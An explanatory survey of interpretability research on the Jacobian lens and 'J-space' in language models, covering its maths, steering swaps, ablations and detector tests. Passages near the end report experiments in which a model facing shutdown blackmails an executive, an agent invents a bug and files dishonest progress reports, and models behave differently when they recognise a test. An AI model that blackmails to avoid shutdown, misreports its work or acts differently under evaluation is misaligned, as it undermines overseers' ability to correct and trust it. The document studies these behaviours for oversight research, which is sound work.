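Each round multiplies the part of a vector along vᵢ by σᵢ². If the gains are 3 and 1, five rounds multiply the ratio of the stronger part to the weaker one by 59,049. Without step 3, all k vectors would end up pointing the same way. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand recover the leading vectors in roughly 15 forward passes per layer pair. According to *Power Steering*, a post on the same method, the iteration converged in under five rounds on every model and layer pair tested.

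The directions found depend on which output the Jacobian maps to. *An Exploration of the J-Lens* decomposes the map from a layer to the token scores, so its leading direction is the step of length 1 that changes the scores most. Subtracting the average unembedding row from every row before the decomposition removes any change that is the same for all tokens.

Singular vectors have no labels, so a researcher has to interpret them by decoding them into tokens, as Golden does, or by adding them to hidden states and reading what the model writes.

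### Deep causal transcoding

Deep causal transcoding looks for steering directions without labelled texts. It uses some prompts, a source layer and a target layer several layers later. Let Δ(θ) be the average change at the target layer when we add a vector θ at the source layer. The method fits a small network to this change:

Δ(θ) ≈ α₁f(v₁ · θ)u₁ + α₂f(v₂ · θ)u₂ + …

Each term measures how far θ points along an input direction vᵢ, applies a function f, and writes the result along an output direction uᵢ with strength αᵢ. The input directions are the candidates for steering. The two layers are far apart because the effects of most random changes fade with depth, so one whose effect persists is more likely to matter.

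In the linear version, f(t) = t, so the right-hand side is a matrix times θ, and fitting it means splitting the Jacobian into a sum of terms. The singular value decomposition finds all the true directions if the input directions are orthogonal to each other, the output directions are orthogonal to each other, and the strengths are all different.

But concept directions usually overlap. Suppose the layers read a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) with equal strength and write the results along two perpendicular output directions. The decomposition returns (0.89, 0.45) with a gain of 1.26 and (0.45, −0.89) with a gain of 0.63. These are the directions of a + b and a − b, so steering along the first would trigger both effects. More prompts would not help, because a matrix can be split into two rank-one terms in infinitely many ways, and the decomposition picks the split with perpendicular directions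 whether or not the model computes that way. The linear version also cannot find more directions than the model has dimensions.

Second derivatives remove much of this ambiguity. If f(t) = t², the change in the example is

Δ(θ) = (a · θ)²u₁ + (b · θ)²u₂

For an output direction w in the plane of u₁ and u₂, the second derivatives of w · Δ form a matrix proportional to c₁aaᵀ + c₂bbᵀ, where c₁ and c₂ are the inner products of w with u₁ and u₂. This matrix has rank 1 only when w lines up with u₁ or u₂, and it then depends only on a or only on b. Second derivatives therefore distinguish u₁ and u₂ from the other directions in the plane, which first derivatives cannot do because they give a single row vector for every w.

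The quadratic version fits the second derivatives and can recover overlapping directions if they aren't too close together, but computing second derivatives takes extra computation. An exponential version uses a function with derivatives of every order but needs only ordinary backward passes, taken with the candidate vectors already added at full strength R. Before each round, the procedure makes the candidates perpendicular so that they don't all converge on the same direction, then lets them overlap again.

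The strength R determines which derivatives matter, because the order-n term grows as Rⁿ. If R is very small, the Jacobian dominates and the mixing problem returns. If R is very large, high-order terms dominate, and these may have little to do with how the model normally behaves.

### Projecting onto the span of concept vectors

A researcher with a few named vectors can make them the columns of a matrix D and split a hidden state h into two parts. The first part, DD⁺h, is the closest point to h in the vectors' span, the set of all their weighted sums. The remainder, h − DD⁺h, is at right angles to all the vectors. In the earlier example with "spider" at (1, 0, 0) and "ant" at (0.6, 0.8, 0), the state (4.6, 0.8, 7) splits into (4.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 7).

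Removing overlapping vectors one at a time gives a different result. Removing "spider" leaves (0, 0.8, 7). Removing "ant" from that leaves (−0.38, 0.29, 7), which again has a component along "spider".

The span treats every direction inside it alike. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) may stand for nearly the same concept, but together they span the whole plane, so removing their span also removes (0, 1), which resembles neither vector. The coefficients also become unstable. The state (1, 1) is −9 times the first vector plus 10 times the second, and these two large terms mostly cancel.

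Removing any subspace can do some damage, so a test needs a random subspace of the same dimension for comparison. *A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) used this control when removing the span of ten J-lens vectors.

### J-space as a set defined by sparsity

The span of all the J-lens vectors is not a useful subspace in the layers where the lens works best. The vectors outnumber the dimensions of the hidden state, and according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they typically span the full space, so projecting a hidden state onto their span would return it unchanged.

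The early layers are an exception, because the vectors there occupy a low-rank subspace. The number of dimensions the vectors occupy rises sharply about a third of the way through the model. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* reports a similar rise in two families of vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek-VL2.

The Anthropic researchers therefore limit how many vectors a sum may contain. They define the J-space as the set of all sums of k J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. With LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens and k = 25, there are about 10⁸⁷ cones.

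*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) stresses that a union of cones is not a subspace. Adding two points in the J-space can give a point outside it, because the sum may need 50 vectors. No single matrix projects onto the J-space, because the nearest cone depends on the hidden state.

Requiring non-negative weights rules out cancelling pairs such as −9 and 10. But the formal definition in the Anthropic appendix uses the distance to the span of each set of vectors, which allows negative weights. This distance equals the distance under non-negative weights only when the best unrestricted weights are non-negative.

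### Gradient pursuit

Finding the best 25 vectors exactly would mean comparing an astronomical number of combinations. The Anthropic researchers use gradient pursuit, which builds the list one vector at a time:

1. Start with an empty list and set the residual r equal to the hidden state h.
2. Take the inner product of r with every J-lens vector and add the vector with the largest one to the list.
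3. Take the inner products of r with the vectors on the list. They give the change in the weights that reduces the squared error fastest.
4. Change the weights in that direction by the amount that reduces the error most, and set any negative weight to zero.
5. Subtract the weighted sum from h to get a new r. Return to step 2 until the list has k vectors or no vector has a positive inner product with r.

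The gradient in the name is the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the weights. The model's own derivatives are used only in the J-lens vectors.

Dawlah and colleagues use orthogonal matching pursuit, a close relative of gradient pursuit that finds the best weights exactly in each round. In the example with "spider" and "ant", the relevant part of the state is (4.6, 0.8). Both methods first choose "spider" with a weight of 4.6 and then add "ant". Orthogonal matching pursuit then changes the weights to 4 and 1, the amounts we put in. Gradient pursuit takes a single gradient step and gets 4.6 and 0.64, so it needs less computation but is approximate.

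A sparse decomposition can give a very different list from the top scores. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 0, 2), made of 3 parts "Spain" and 2 parts "seven". The vocabulary also has vectors for "Spanish" and "Madrid" that point almost the same way as "Spain".

| Token | J-lens vector | Inner product with the state | Inner product after removing "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
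| Spanish | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 2.88 | 0 |
| Madrid | (0.96, −0.28, 0) | 2.88 | 0 |
| seven | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

"Spain", "Spanish" and "Madrid" have the three highest scores, and "seven" has the lowest. The pursuit chooses "Spain" and subtracts it, after which only "seven" explains any of the remainder. It stops with two vectors and the correct weights.

The same vectors show how a decomposition can mislead. Adding one part "Spanish" to one part "Madrid" gives the state (1.92, 0, 0), which is also 1.92 parts "Spain". The pursuit returns only "Spain". Both decompositions reproduce the state exactly, so the state alone gives no reason to prefer either.

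*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes reading a direction by ranking tokens and by decomposing it with non-negative weights. The ranking also shows the lowest-scoring tokens, which the decomposition leaves out.

### How many vectors, and how much variance

To get the figure of 25, the Anthropic researchers added J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a vector from a random set of the same size did. Almost no vectors passed this test in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. In the middle layers, the median number that passed was about 25.

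Several vectors can represent one idea, so this doesn't mean that the model holds 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of them were among the lens's top 25 tokens at any point across all the middle layers, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared among the top tokens once the model had read the first few, including words that it had not yet read.

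The J-space accounts for a small share of the variance in hidden states. With k set to the median number of active vectors, this share never exceeded 10 per cent after subtracting the share explained by random vectors. The researchers also split concept vectors, built from the "Tell me about" prompts described earlier, into a J-space part with 16 vectors and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

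A direction's influence on the output depends on both how much hidden states vary along it and how much the later layers amplify or shrink that variation. Suppose hidden states have a standard deviation of 10 along direction A and 3 along direction B, and the later layers multiply A by 0.1 and B by 5. B then accounts for 9 of the 109 units of variance in the hidden states, or about 8 per cent. In the output, A contributes a variance of 1 and B a variance of 225, so B accounts for more than 99 per cent.

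The Anthropic researchers passed single directions through the next feed-forward block and measured the length of the output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as long as those from random directions, while the directions that individual neurons write produced outputs about as long as the random ones. This is a rough measure, since a block never receives a direction on its own. Swapping only the J-space part of a concept vector also changes the model's answers far more often than swapping only the remainder.

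### What the J-space part leaves out

Much of what a model represents is outside the J-space. The Anthropic researchers examined sparse autoencoder features, which are directions from a network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few of its learned directions. Excluding features that simply promote the next word, at most about 15 per cent were closely aligned with a small set of J-lens vectors. Many of the others track syntax or bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

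Some of the missing information is about how concepts relate. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts in different roles. Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from the last token's hidden state whether a given person was acting or acted upon. They tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models on 2,400 sentences each.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy on the three models |
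|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Hidden state without its J-space part | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Random subspace of 16 dimensions | 0.59 to 0.64 |
| J-space part, 16 vectors | 0.57 to 0.59 |

Guessing would give 0.50, so a probe can get almost no information about roles from the J-space part. Two details weaken the comparison. The random subspace is the same for every sentence, while the 16 J-lens vectors change with each sentence, which makes them harder for a probe to use. The probes also failed when trained on some pairs of people and tested on another, even with the full hidden state, so the high accuracies may partly reflect the particular words.

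### Similar geometry in different models

In their November 2026 study, Murphy and Brostow compared the J-lens vectors of 45 language, vision and multimodal models. They use "J-space" to mean the arrangement of the vectors themselves, with no limit on how many can be active.

For 1,456 words, they computed the cosine between every pair of J-lens vectors in each model and compared the resulting tables. Their similarity score, centred kernel alignment, is 1 if two tables are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between language models from different families, the average score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. When the words were shuffled, the score was 0.002.

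Much of this agreement comes from the unembedding matrix, whose rows alone score 0.64. Untrained layers with the trained unembedding scored 0.57. The trained layers therefore add about 0.2.

If two sets of vectors have the same inner products up to a common scale, a rotation (possibly with a reflection) maps one set onto the other, up to that scale. Murphy and Brostow fitted such a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words. They then rotated the vectors of 300 other words from one model into the other and steered with them. The effects on the remaining vocabulary correlated with those of the receiving model's own vectors at 0.78 at mid-depth and 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation did about 92 per cent as well. A rotation fitted to ordinary hidden states reached 0.81, so the similarity isn't specific to derivatives.

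The language–vision result is weaker. Murphy and Brostow used image classifiers that learned 1,000 categories from photographs and never saw text. Adding a language model's rotated vector for a category to every patch of an image raised that category's score, relative to the others, by 3.10 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds by about 20. The classifier's own vector raised it by 13.5, so the language model's vector had 23 per cent of that effect. Transfers from classifiers to language models reached 20 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vector.

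About two thirds of the rise also went to related categories. The intended category beat all its relatives in 47 per cent of tests, against 29 per cent by chance. Agreement "up to a rotation" means that a rotation does nearly as well as any other linear map, reaching 84 to 85 per cent of its effect, not that rotating one model's vectors reproduces the other's. Image models without a built-in step that assigns meanings to their outputs, such as the self-supervised DINO models, showed no such agreement in their J-lens vectors.

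### J-lens vectors as a dictionary for reasoning states

J-lens vectors for the same token point in different directions at different layers, but they share the token as a label. *J-CoT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) uses these labels to pass information between rounds of reasoning. Ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning writes out each intermediate step as text, while J-CoT passes on a list of weighted tokens that need not form a sentence.

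They add eight extra positions after the prompt in Qwen3-8B and repeat three operations:

1. At layer 28, write the hidden state at each extra position as a non-negative sum of J-lens vectors.
2. Rebuild a vector from the same weights, using the layer-12 vectors for the same tokens, and add it to the state that the prompt alone produced at layer 12.
3. Run layers 13 to 28 again.

They stop when the weights settle or after eight rounds, and the model then answers. To find the weights a, Wu and colleagues minimize

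½‖h − Da‖² + λ₁(sum of a) + ½λ₂‖a‖²

where the columns of D are J-lens vectors scaled to length 1. The λ₁ term pushes small weights to zero, so the number of active vectors depends on the state. The λ₂ term keeps the solution stable when vectors overlap.

Across eight tests of mathematics, science and programming, J-CoT averaged 47.9 per cent without extra training. Written reasoning averaged 45.8, and the best rival method that passes hidden states directly averaged 47.5. J-CoT's lead over that rival is smaller than the variation between runs. Training the extra positions and the strength with which the model reads the weights back raised J-CoT's average to 50.2.

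In a separate comparison, replacing the J-lens vectors with a learned representation lowered accuracy from 53.9 to 50.9 per cent. Fixing the number of vectors at six per position lowered it only to 53.0. The J-lens vectors are a useful format for carrying information, but the scores don't measure whether the tokens name what the model is thinking about. Wu and colleagues say their method doesn't need the labels to be complete concepts.

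### How the cut-off shapes claims about dimension

Whether a concept counts as low-dimensional usually depends on how the researcher chose to measure dimension. Suppose a Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and nine of 3. Its rank is 10, its stable rank is 1.81, and keeping 90 per cent of the sum of squares takes eight directions. Golden's stable ranks near 1 therefore don't mean that one direction is enough for every purpose.

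Cut-offs based on absolute size are worse. *Gathered, Not Admitted* explains that multiplying all the hidden states at a layer by a constant can leave the model's function unchanged if later layers compensate, but it changes every gain in the Jacobian. A rule such as "keep gains above 1" therefore has no fixed meaning, while the stable rank and percentage shares are unaffected by the rescaling.

Some methods also return a single direction regardless of how many dimensions the model uses for a concept. Chanin and colleagues obtain one vector for "located in England", but they compute it with an inverse of rank about 200. The Jacobian lens gives each day of the week its own vector. If the seven vectors lay evenly around a circle, they would span two dimensions, and slight irregularities could raise this to as many as seven. The day of the week would then have one, two or seven dimensions, depending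 on whether we counted the vectors needed for one day, the dimensions of the circle or the rank of the set.

Sparsity depends on the vocabulary in the same way. A state that needs separate vectors for "black" and "hole" may need only one if the vocabulary includes a vector for "black hole". The J-space also grows with k, so its share of the variance can only rise. The Anthropic researchers use ten vectors when they remove J-space contents, 16 when they split concept vectors and about 25 when they measure capacity. Their figures of 6 to 7 per cent and 10 per cent therefore come from different cut-offs as well as different kinds of vector.

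## Tests of whether the directions cause what they name

A J-lens vector is by definition the direction that raises one token's score fastest on average. Adding the vector for "rugby" to a hidden state should therefore make a model more likely to write "rugby", even if the model never uses that direction to represent the sport. Counting how often the word appears only tests whether the linear approximation holds for a large step. The causality scores of relation maps have a similar weakness, because Hernandez and colleagues compute each edit from the target answer.

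A more demanding test is whether swapping one concept for another also changes consequences that the word doesn't name. If replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6, later layers must have worked out the new answer from the new concept, unless the vector for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6". A fair test has to rule that out and compare the vectors with directions found in other ways, since any direction associated with ants might work just as well.

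*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains the largest set of such tests. Most of them use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Naming a chosen or planted concept

In the simplest experiment, the Anthropic researchers told the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it in one word. At every token position, they swapped the J-lens vector for the model's choice with the vector for another item in the category. They picked the new item at random from outside the model's ten most likely answers. When the model had chosen soccer and the researchers swapped in rugby, it answered "Rugby". The new item was among the model's top five predictions in 88 per cent of trials.

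This result is likely given how the vectors are defined, so the researchers repeated the swap with directions that don't come from derivatives. They split the "Tell me about" concept vectors into a J-space part (16 J-lens vectors) and a remainder, used these for the swaps, and rescaled every change to the same size.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | New item in the top five |
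|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | about 93% | 5% |

The J-space part has 6.5 per cent of the variance, so it is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Giving both parts the same size enlarges it almost four times relative to the remainder. The table therefore compares the effects of the two parts per unit of length, not how much each contributes when the model runs normally.

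To find out how the remainder had an effect, the researchers repeated the remainder swaps while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run. The success rate fell to zero, so the remainder had worked only by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

In the injected-thought test, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its hidden states. They started its reply with a claim to have detected one and let the model name it. Adding a single J-lens vector throughout the user's message made the model name that concept in most trials. With the vector for "lightning", the word didn't appear until the reply had to name the thought, so the vector doesn't simply make the model say the word at the next opportunity. The J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well as the J-lens vector, while the rest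 of the concept vector produced few reports even at several times the strength.

The Jacobian lens selects vectors by their average effect on later tokens, so it is less surprising than it sounds that one of them changes a much later word. The result shows that the derivative's prediction still holds when the vector is applied at full strength and the affected word is far away, but it is weak evidence that the model inspects its own state.

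A small group of attention heads seems to carry the injected concept to the reply. The Anthropic researchers picked the 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers whose weights best amplify and copy J-lens vectors. Switching these heads off cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads in the same layers didn't lower it. On ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

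### Swapping a step in the reasoning

The strongest evidence comes from prompts where the swapped concept appears in neither the question nor the answer. On 50 two-step factual questions like the one about spiders, swapping the unstated concept for a random one from the same category made the answer that matched the new concept rank first in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

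The researchers also swapped the answers' own vectors and varied the layers at which they intervened, to check whether the new vector already contained the answer. If the "ant" vector worked only because it contained some of the "6" vector, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But swapping the unstated concept took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer.

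The researchers then repeated the comparison with directions from other sources. For each unstated concept, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply it in different ways and subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space part, now built from 25 J-lens vectors, made up 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance. Over 90 prompts, swapping this part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, about the same as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60 per cent). Swapping the remainder worked in 28 per cent of trials, much more often than in the naming experiment, but this fell to 6 per cent when they held the J-space coordinates fixed.

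Other examples change something further removed from the swapped word:

- Sonnet 4.5 completed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" at every token position changed the ending to "the morning light". The swap therefore also changed the word before the rhyme.
- Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big". Swapping the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".
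- The model had to choose A or B after reading that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt. Exchanging these directions between the two versions of the prompt reversed both choices.

Several different computations can also use the same vector. The Anthropic researchers wrote four question templates for each of four categories, for example asking for a country's capital, language or continent, and applied the same swap whatever the question. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Success varied widely by category, from 42 of 48 trials for countries to none of 48 for numbers, with months and animals in between. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them may not match the vectors of the number tokens.

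### Uses that a swap doesn't affect

Some of the most informative results are cases where changing a vector failed to change the model's behavior. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the vector for the passage's language with that of another, for instance "Spanish" with "French". When asked, the model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. This pattern held across eight passages.

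A second experiment used passages with lines of a fixed width. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. When the model continued the text, the swap did not change where it broke the lines, and the lens showed no numbers.

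The swaps probably do more than damage the model generally, because the same change alters some answers and leaves other behaviour intact. The results also show that the J-lens vector for "Spanish" can't be the model's only representation of the language, so removing it doesn't remove the information.

### Removing the J-space

The Anthropic researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next words, so that the removal would affect reasoning more than output. Removing directions over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near-perfect to near zero, but changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less.

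Of the 14 tasks tested, the removal barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar or finding an answer in a given passage. It greatly reduced performance on trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets, and Sonnet 4.5 fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On school mathematics problems, the removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which makes sense if writing replaces some of the storage inside the model.

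The researchers interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but the division partly just describes the results. They acknowledge that it isn't always obvious which tasks need the J-space, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined for a language model as not depending on it. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition. Task format may also affect the results, since small errors have more chances to build up in long texts, although this wouldn't explain the drop on trivia questions.

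The researchers also tested removing single concepts, using 63 prompts that imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in the earlier part of the middle layers left the naming answers almost unchanged, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. In this test, a direction built to promote a word helped the model avoid saying it, which would be unexpected if the vector only promoted its word.

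Another experiment tested directions that training had added. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for them, then tested it without interruptions. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, the average dishonesty score of its progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a test with deceptive role-play instructions, the removal reversed only part of the improvement and made the untrained model worse.

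### Comparison with other lenses and with sparse autoencoders

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) recovers unstated concepts better than the logit and tuned lenses do, and its vectors have a larger effect on the model. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the unstated concept changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector for that concept. Swaps along J-lens vectors also changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors in all three sizes of Claude model. The Anthropic researchers still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice because it captures much of the same content in later layers.

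The comparison with sparse autoencoders tests how well the lens reads hidden states, not whether its directions cause what they name. A Claude model acting as an automated investigator judged 18 claims about what had happened inside Opus 4.6 during six transcripts. It could query hidden states with the Jacobian lens, sparse autoencoder features or a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe hidden states in sentences. It did modestly better with the lens than with sparse autoencoder features on four claims and worse on one. With the lens, it scored about the same as with the natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts but far lower on the other two (4.5 points against 10.0, and 6.0 against 9.9).

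The benchmark favours the natural-language autoencoder, because its own readings supplied the correct answers. The lens did well considering this disadvantage, and it needs far less training than either alternative. But 18 claims are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

### The review that Anthropic requested

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that models store intermediate results in a space that the lens can partly read. The reviewer finds the swaps in two-step questions, rhymes and the A-or-B choice especially hard to explain otherwise. The arithmetic example also impressed the reviewer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at later layers. Directions computed from differences of averages, which don't depend on the lens, work at the same depths.

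The reviewer considers one rival explanation for the two-step questions. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. A model could then add "French" and "capital" in parallel without first working out the country, and swapping "France" would partly swap "Paris" too. The difference in depth between the two kinds of swap is evidence against this explanation on Claude.

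The reviewer has the least trust in the experiments that use long samples of generated text. In one, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant that learns it will soon be shut down and could blackmail an executive to prevent this. When the Anthropic researchers removed the vectors for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

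The reviewer points out that the removal may only stop the model from writing certain words. Text that a model has already written affects what it does next, so banning those words from its output might have a similar effect. The reviewer still expects the removal to have some effect beyond this, because none of the roughly 52 original runs that didn't mention a test led to blackmail either. If blackmail had been as common in those runs as it was after the removal, we would expect about four cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 per cent, treating the runs as independent.

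The reviewer expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and recommends using it more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them. Errors in the vectors may affect interventions more than readings, because removing an imperfect vector leaves part of the concept behind, and adding one also adds its error.

### The partial replication on Qwen

The reviewer and two colleagues built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts and repeated several experiments, writing new test questions to suit a weaker model.

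| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Dividing the layers into early, middle and late groups by the similarity of their J-lens vectors | Similar but less clean, with four or five groups |
| Telling the model to think about a concept | Moderate success |
| Unstated concepts in multilingual prompts and misspelled words | Replicated |
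| Passages that hint at a concept | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-step factual questions | Weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The reviewer counts this as a replication of the core claims, but some of the examples that were the strongest evidence on Claude failed. The result on two-step questions is what the "France plus capital" explanation predicts. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and often involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The rhyme and arithmetic tests may have failed because of experimental mistakes or because the model is less capable. Until someone determines why these tests failed, the evidence that swaps change intermediate steps is much stronger for Claude than for open models.

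The same researchers also studied Qwen, whose vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared in the lens on puns, crossword clues and unexpected line breaks. Subtracting their vectors made the model less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme, but removing the directions had little effect. The researchers call the result preliminary because strong steering can also damage a model.

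### Independent tests of the lens as a detector

Unlike the tests above, *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* measures how highly each lens ranked the next token and the following few tokens on 60 prompts. Its author describes themselves as a beginner. The Anthropic researchers also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token. The poor results on later tokens are more of a problem for the lens, because it averages over future positions. In GPT-2 medium, its disadvantage against the logit lens grew from 5.0 natural-log units at the next position to 7.3 five positions ahead.

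The experiment also shows that a lens can do well on a ranking test by predicting frequent tokens regardless of the hidden state. When the author kept only the largest 1 per cent of the matrix's entries, the lens beat the logit lens at seven of 11 layers of GPT-2 small. But it had only nine different top predictions across all the prompts, mostly commas, spaces and other common tokens.

Detecting a hidden property is closer to how auditors would use the lens. The Anthropic researchers built a score for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test. They took the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. A natural-language autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts for evaluation awareness. The score distinguished the flagged positions from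 a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853. The AUC is the probability that a random flagged position scores higher than a random unflagged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

An AUC of 0.853 can still mean many false alarms when the property is rare. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that catches half of the 198 flagged positions also catches about 7 per cent of the others, or roughly 65 false alarms for every correct detection. The autoencoder may also flag positions wrongly, so agreement with it doesn't guarantee accuracy.

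*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests the lens against a marker that the model emits. The researchers read the lens at the header that opens the model's reply and measured how well it predicted the marker. They used the Anthropic readout and a version with a longer word list.

| Benchmark | AUC, Anthropic readout | AUC, longer word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
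| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The Anthropic readout was barely better than guessing, but its inventors had offered it only as a proof of concept and expected more words to help. Both columns use the same lens and the same hidden states, so the gap between them shows how much the result depends on a researcher's choice of words. Even the longer list did no better than chance on one of the four benchmarks. On WildChat, both versions beat the 0.562 scored by an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about hidden states.

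Neither test shows whether the lens adds anything to reading the transcript. A reader who commented on the review tested this with an analysis fixed in advance, using Qwen2.5-7B and a model that followed hints without saying so. On new examples, the lens scored 0.746, and a text classifier that counts words and gives rare ones more weight scored 0.690. The lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set. Some signal remained when the commenter removed the model's written reasoning, with a score of 0.620, but removing random passages of the same length gave almost the same score, 0.59.

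The commenter also looked for false positives by scoring inputs with no hidden behaviour against labels copied from matching inputs that had it. The lens scored 0.591, which the commenter describes as chance. However, the interval ran from 0.532 to 0.659, so if guessing scores 0.5, the lens did slightly better than guessing on inputs with nothing to find.

Other researchers use the lens to label directions without testing the labels. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* applies it to directions that separate Qwen3-32B's default assistant behaviour from role-playing. In 26 of 31 languages, the first J-lens vector in the direction's decomposition was the one for "recommendations" or "policies". The steering experiments show that the directions affect how often the model helps with harmful requests, but they don't show that the vectors for those two words contribute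 to that effect.

### Workspace, working memory or selection

The Anthropic researchers interpret their results through global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of consciousness. According to the theory, many specialized brain processes run separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. The workspace has limited capacity, and information enters it suddenly. The researchers argue that the J-space serves the same functions, because models can report its contents, change them on instruction, reason with them and use them for many tasks. They take no position on whether models have experiences. They also note that a language model has no recurrent loops within a single pass, and that they found no clearly separate modules competing for entry.

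To test whether concepts enter the workspace suddenly, the researchers fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two countries' input embeddings in ordinary sentences. In early layers, the hidden state shifted gradually as the blend changed. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other. They measured this without the lens, so the lens can't have produced the jump. But the part of the hidden state outside the J-space showed the same jump somewhat later. A chain of nonlinear layers could also produce such a jump without a shared workspace.

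The evidence for control and limited capacity is also mixed. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on a topic while copying an unrelated sentence, the topic usually appeared in the lens, but mentioning the topic had almost the same effect. The topic appeared less when they told the model it was irrelevant. When the model had to hold two topics, both appeared at the same token about as often as in a control that measured them in separate prompts (0.46 against 0.53). A topic and the answer to a sum appeared together much less often than in their control (0.09 against 0.29). Competition therefore seems to depend on the kind of task, not just on how many things the model has to hold.

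The reviewer prefers to describe this more plainly, as a working memory for intermediate results. A model that answers a two-step question in one pass has to store the first result somewhere in the residual stream. If many parts of the model produce and use a concept such as basketball, sharing one direction for it is efficient. A concept that only one part produces and only one other part uses might have a private direction that the lens would miss. This account explains the swaps without any claim about consciousness. The reviewer has no firm opinion on whether the comparison with the brain is right.

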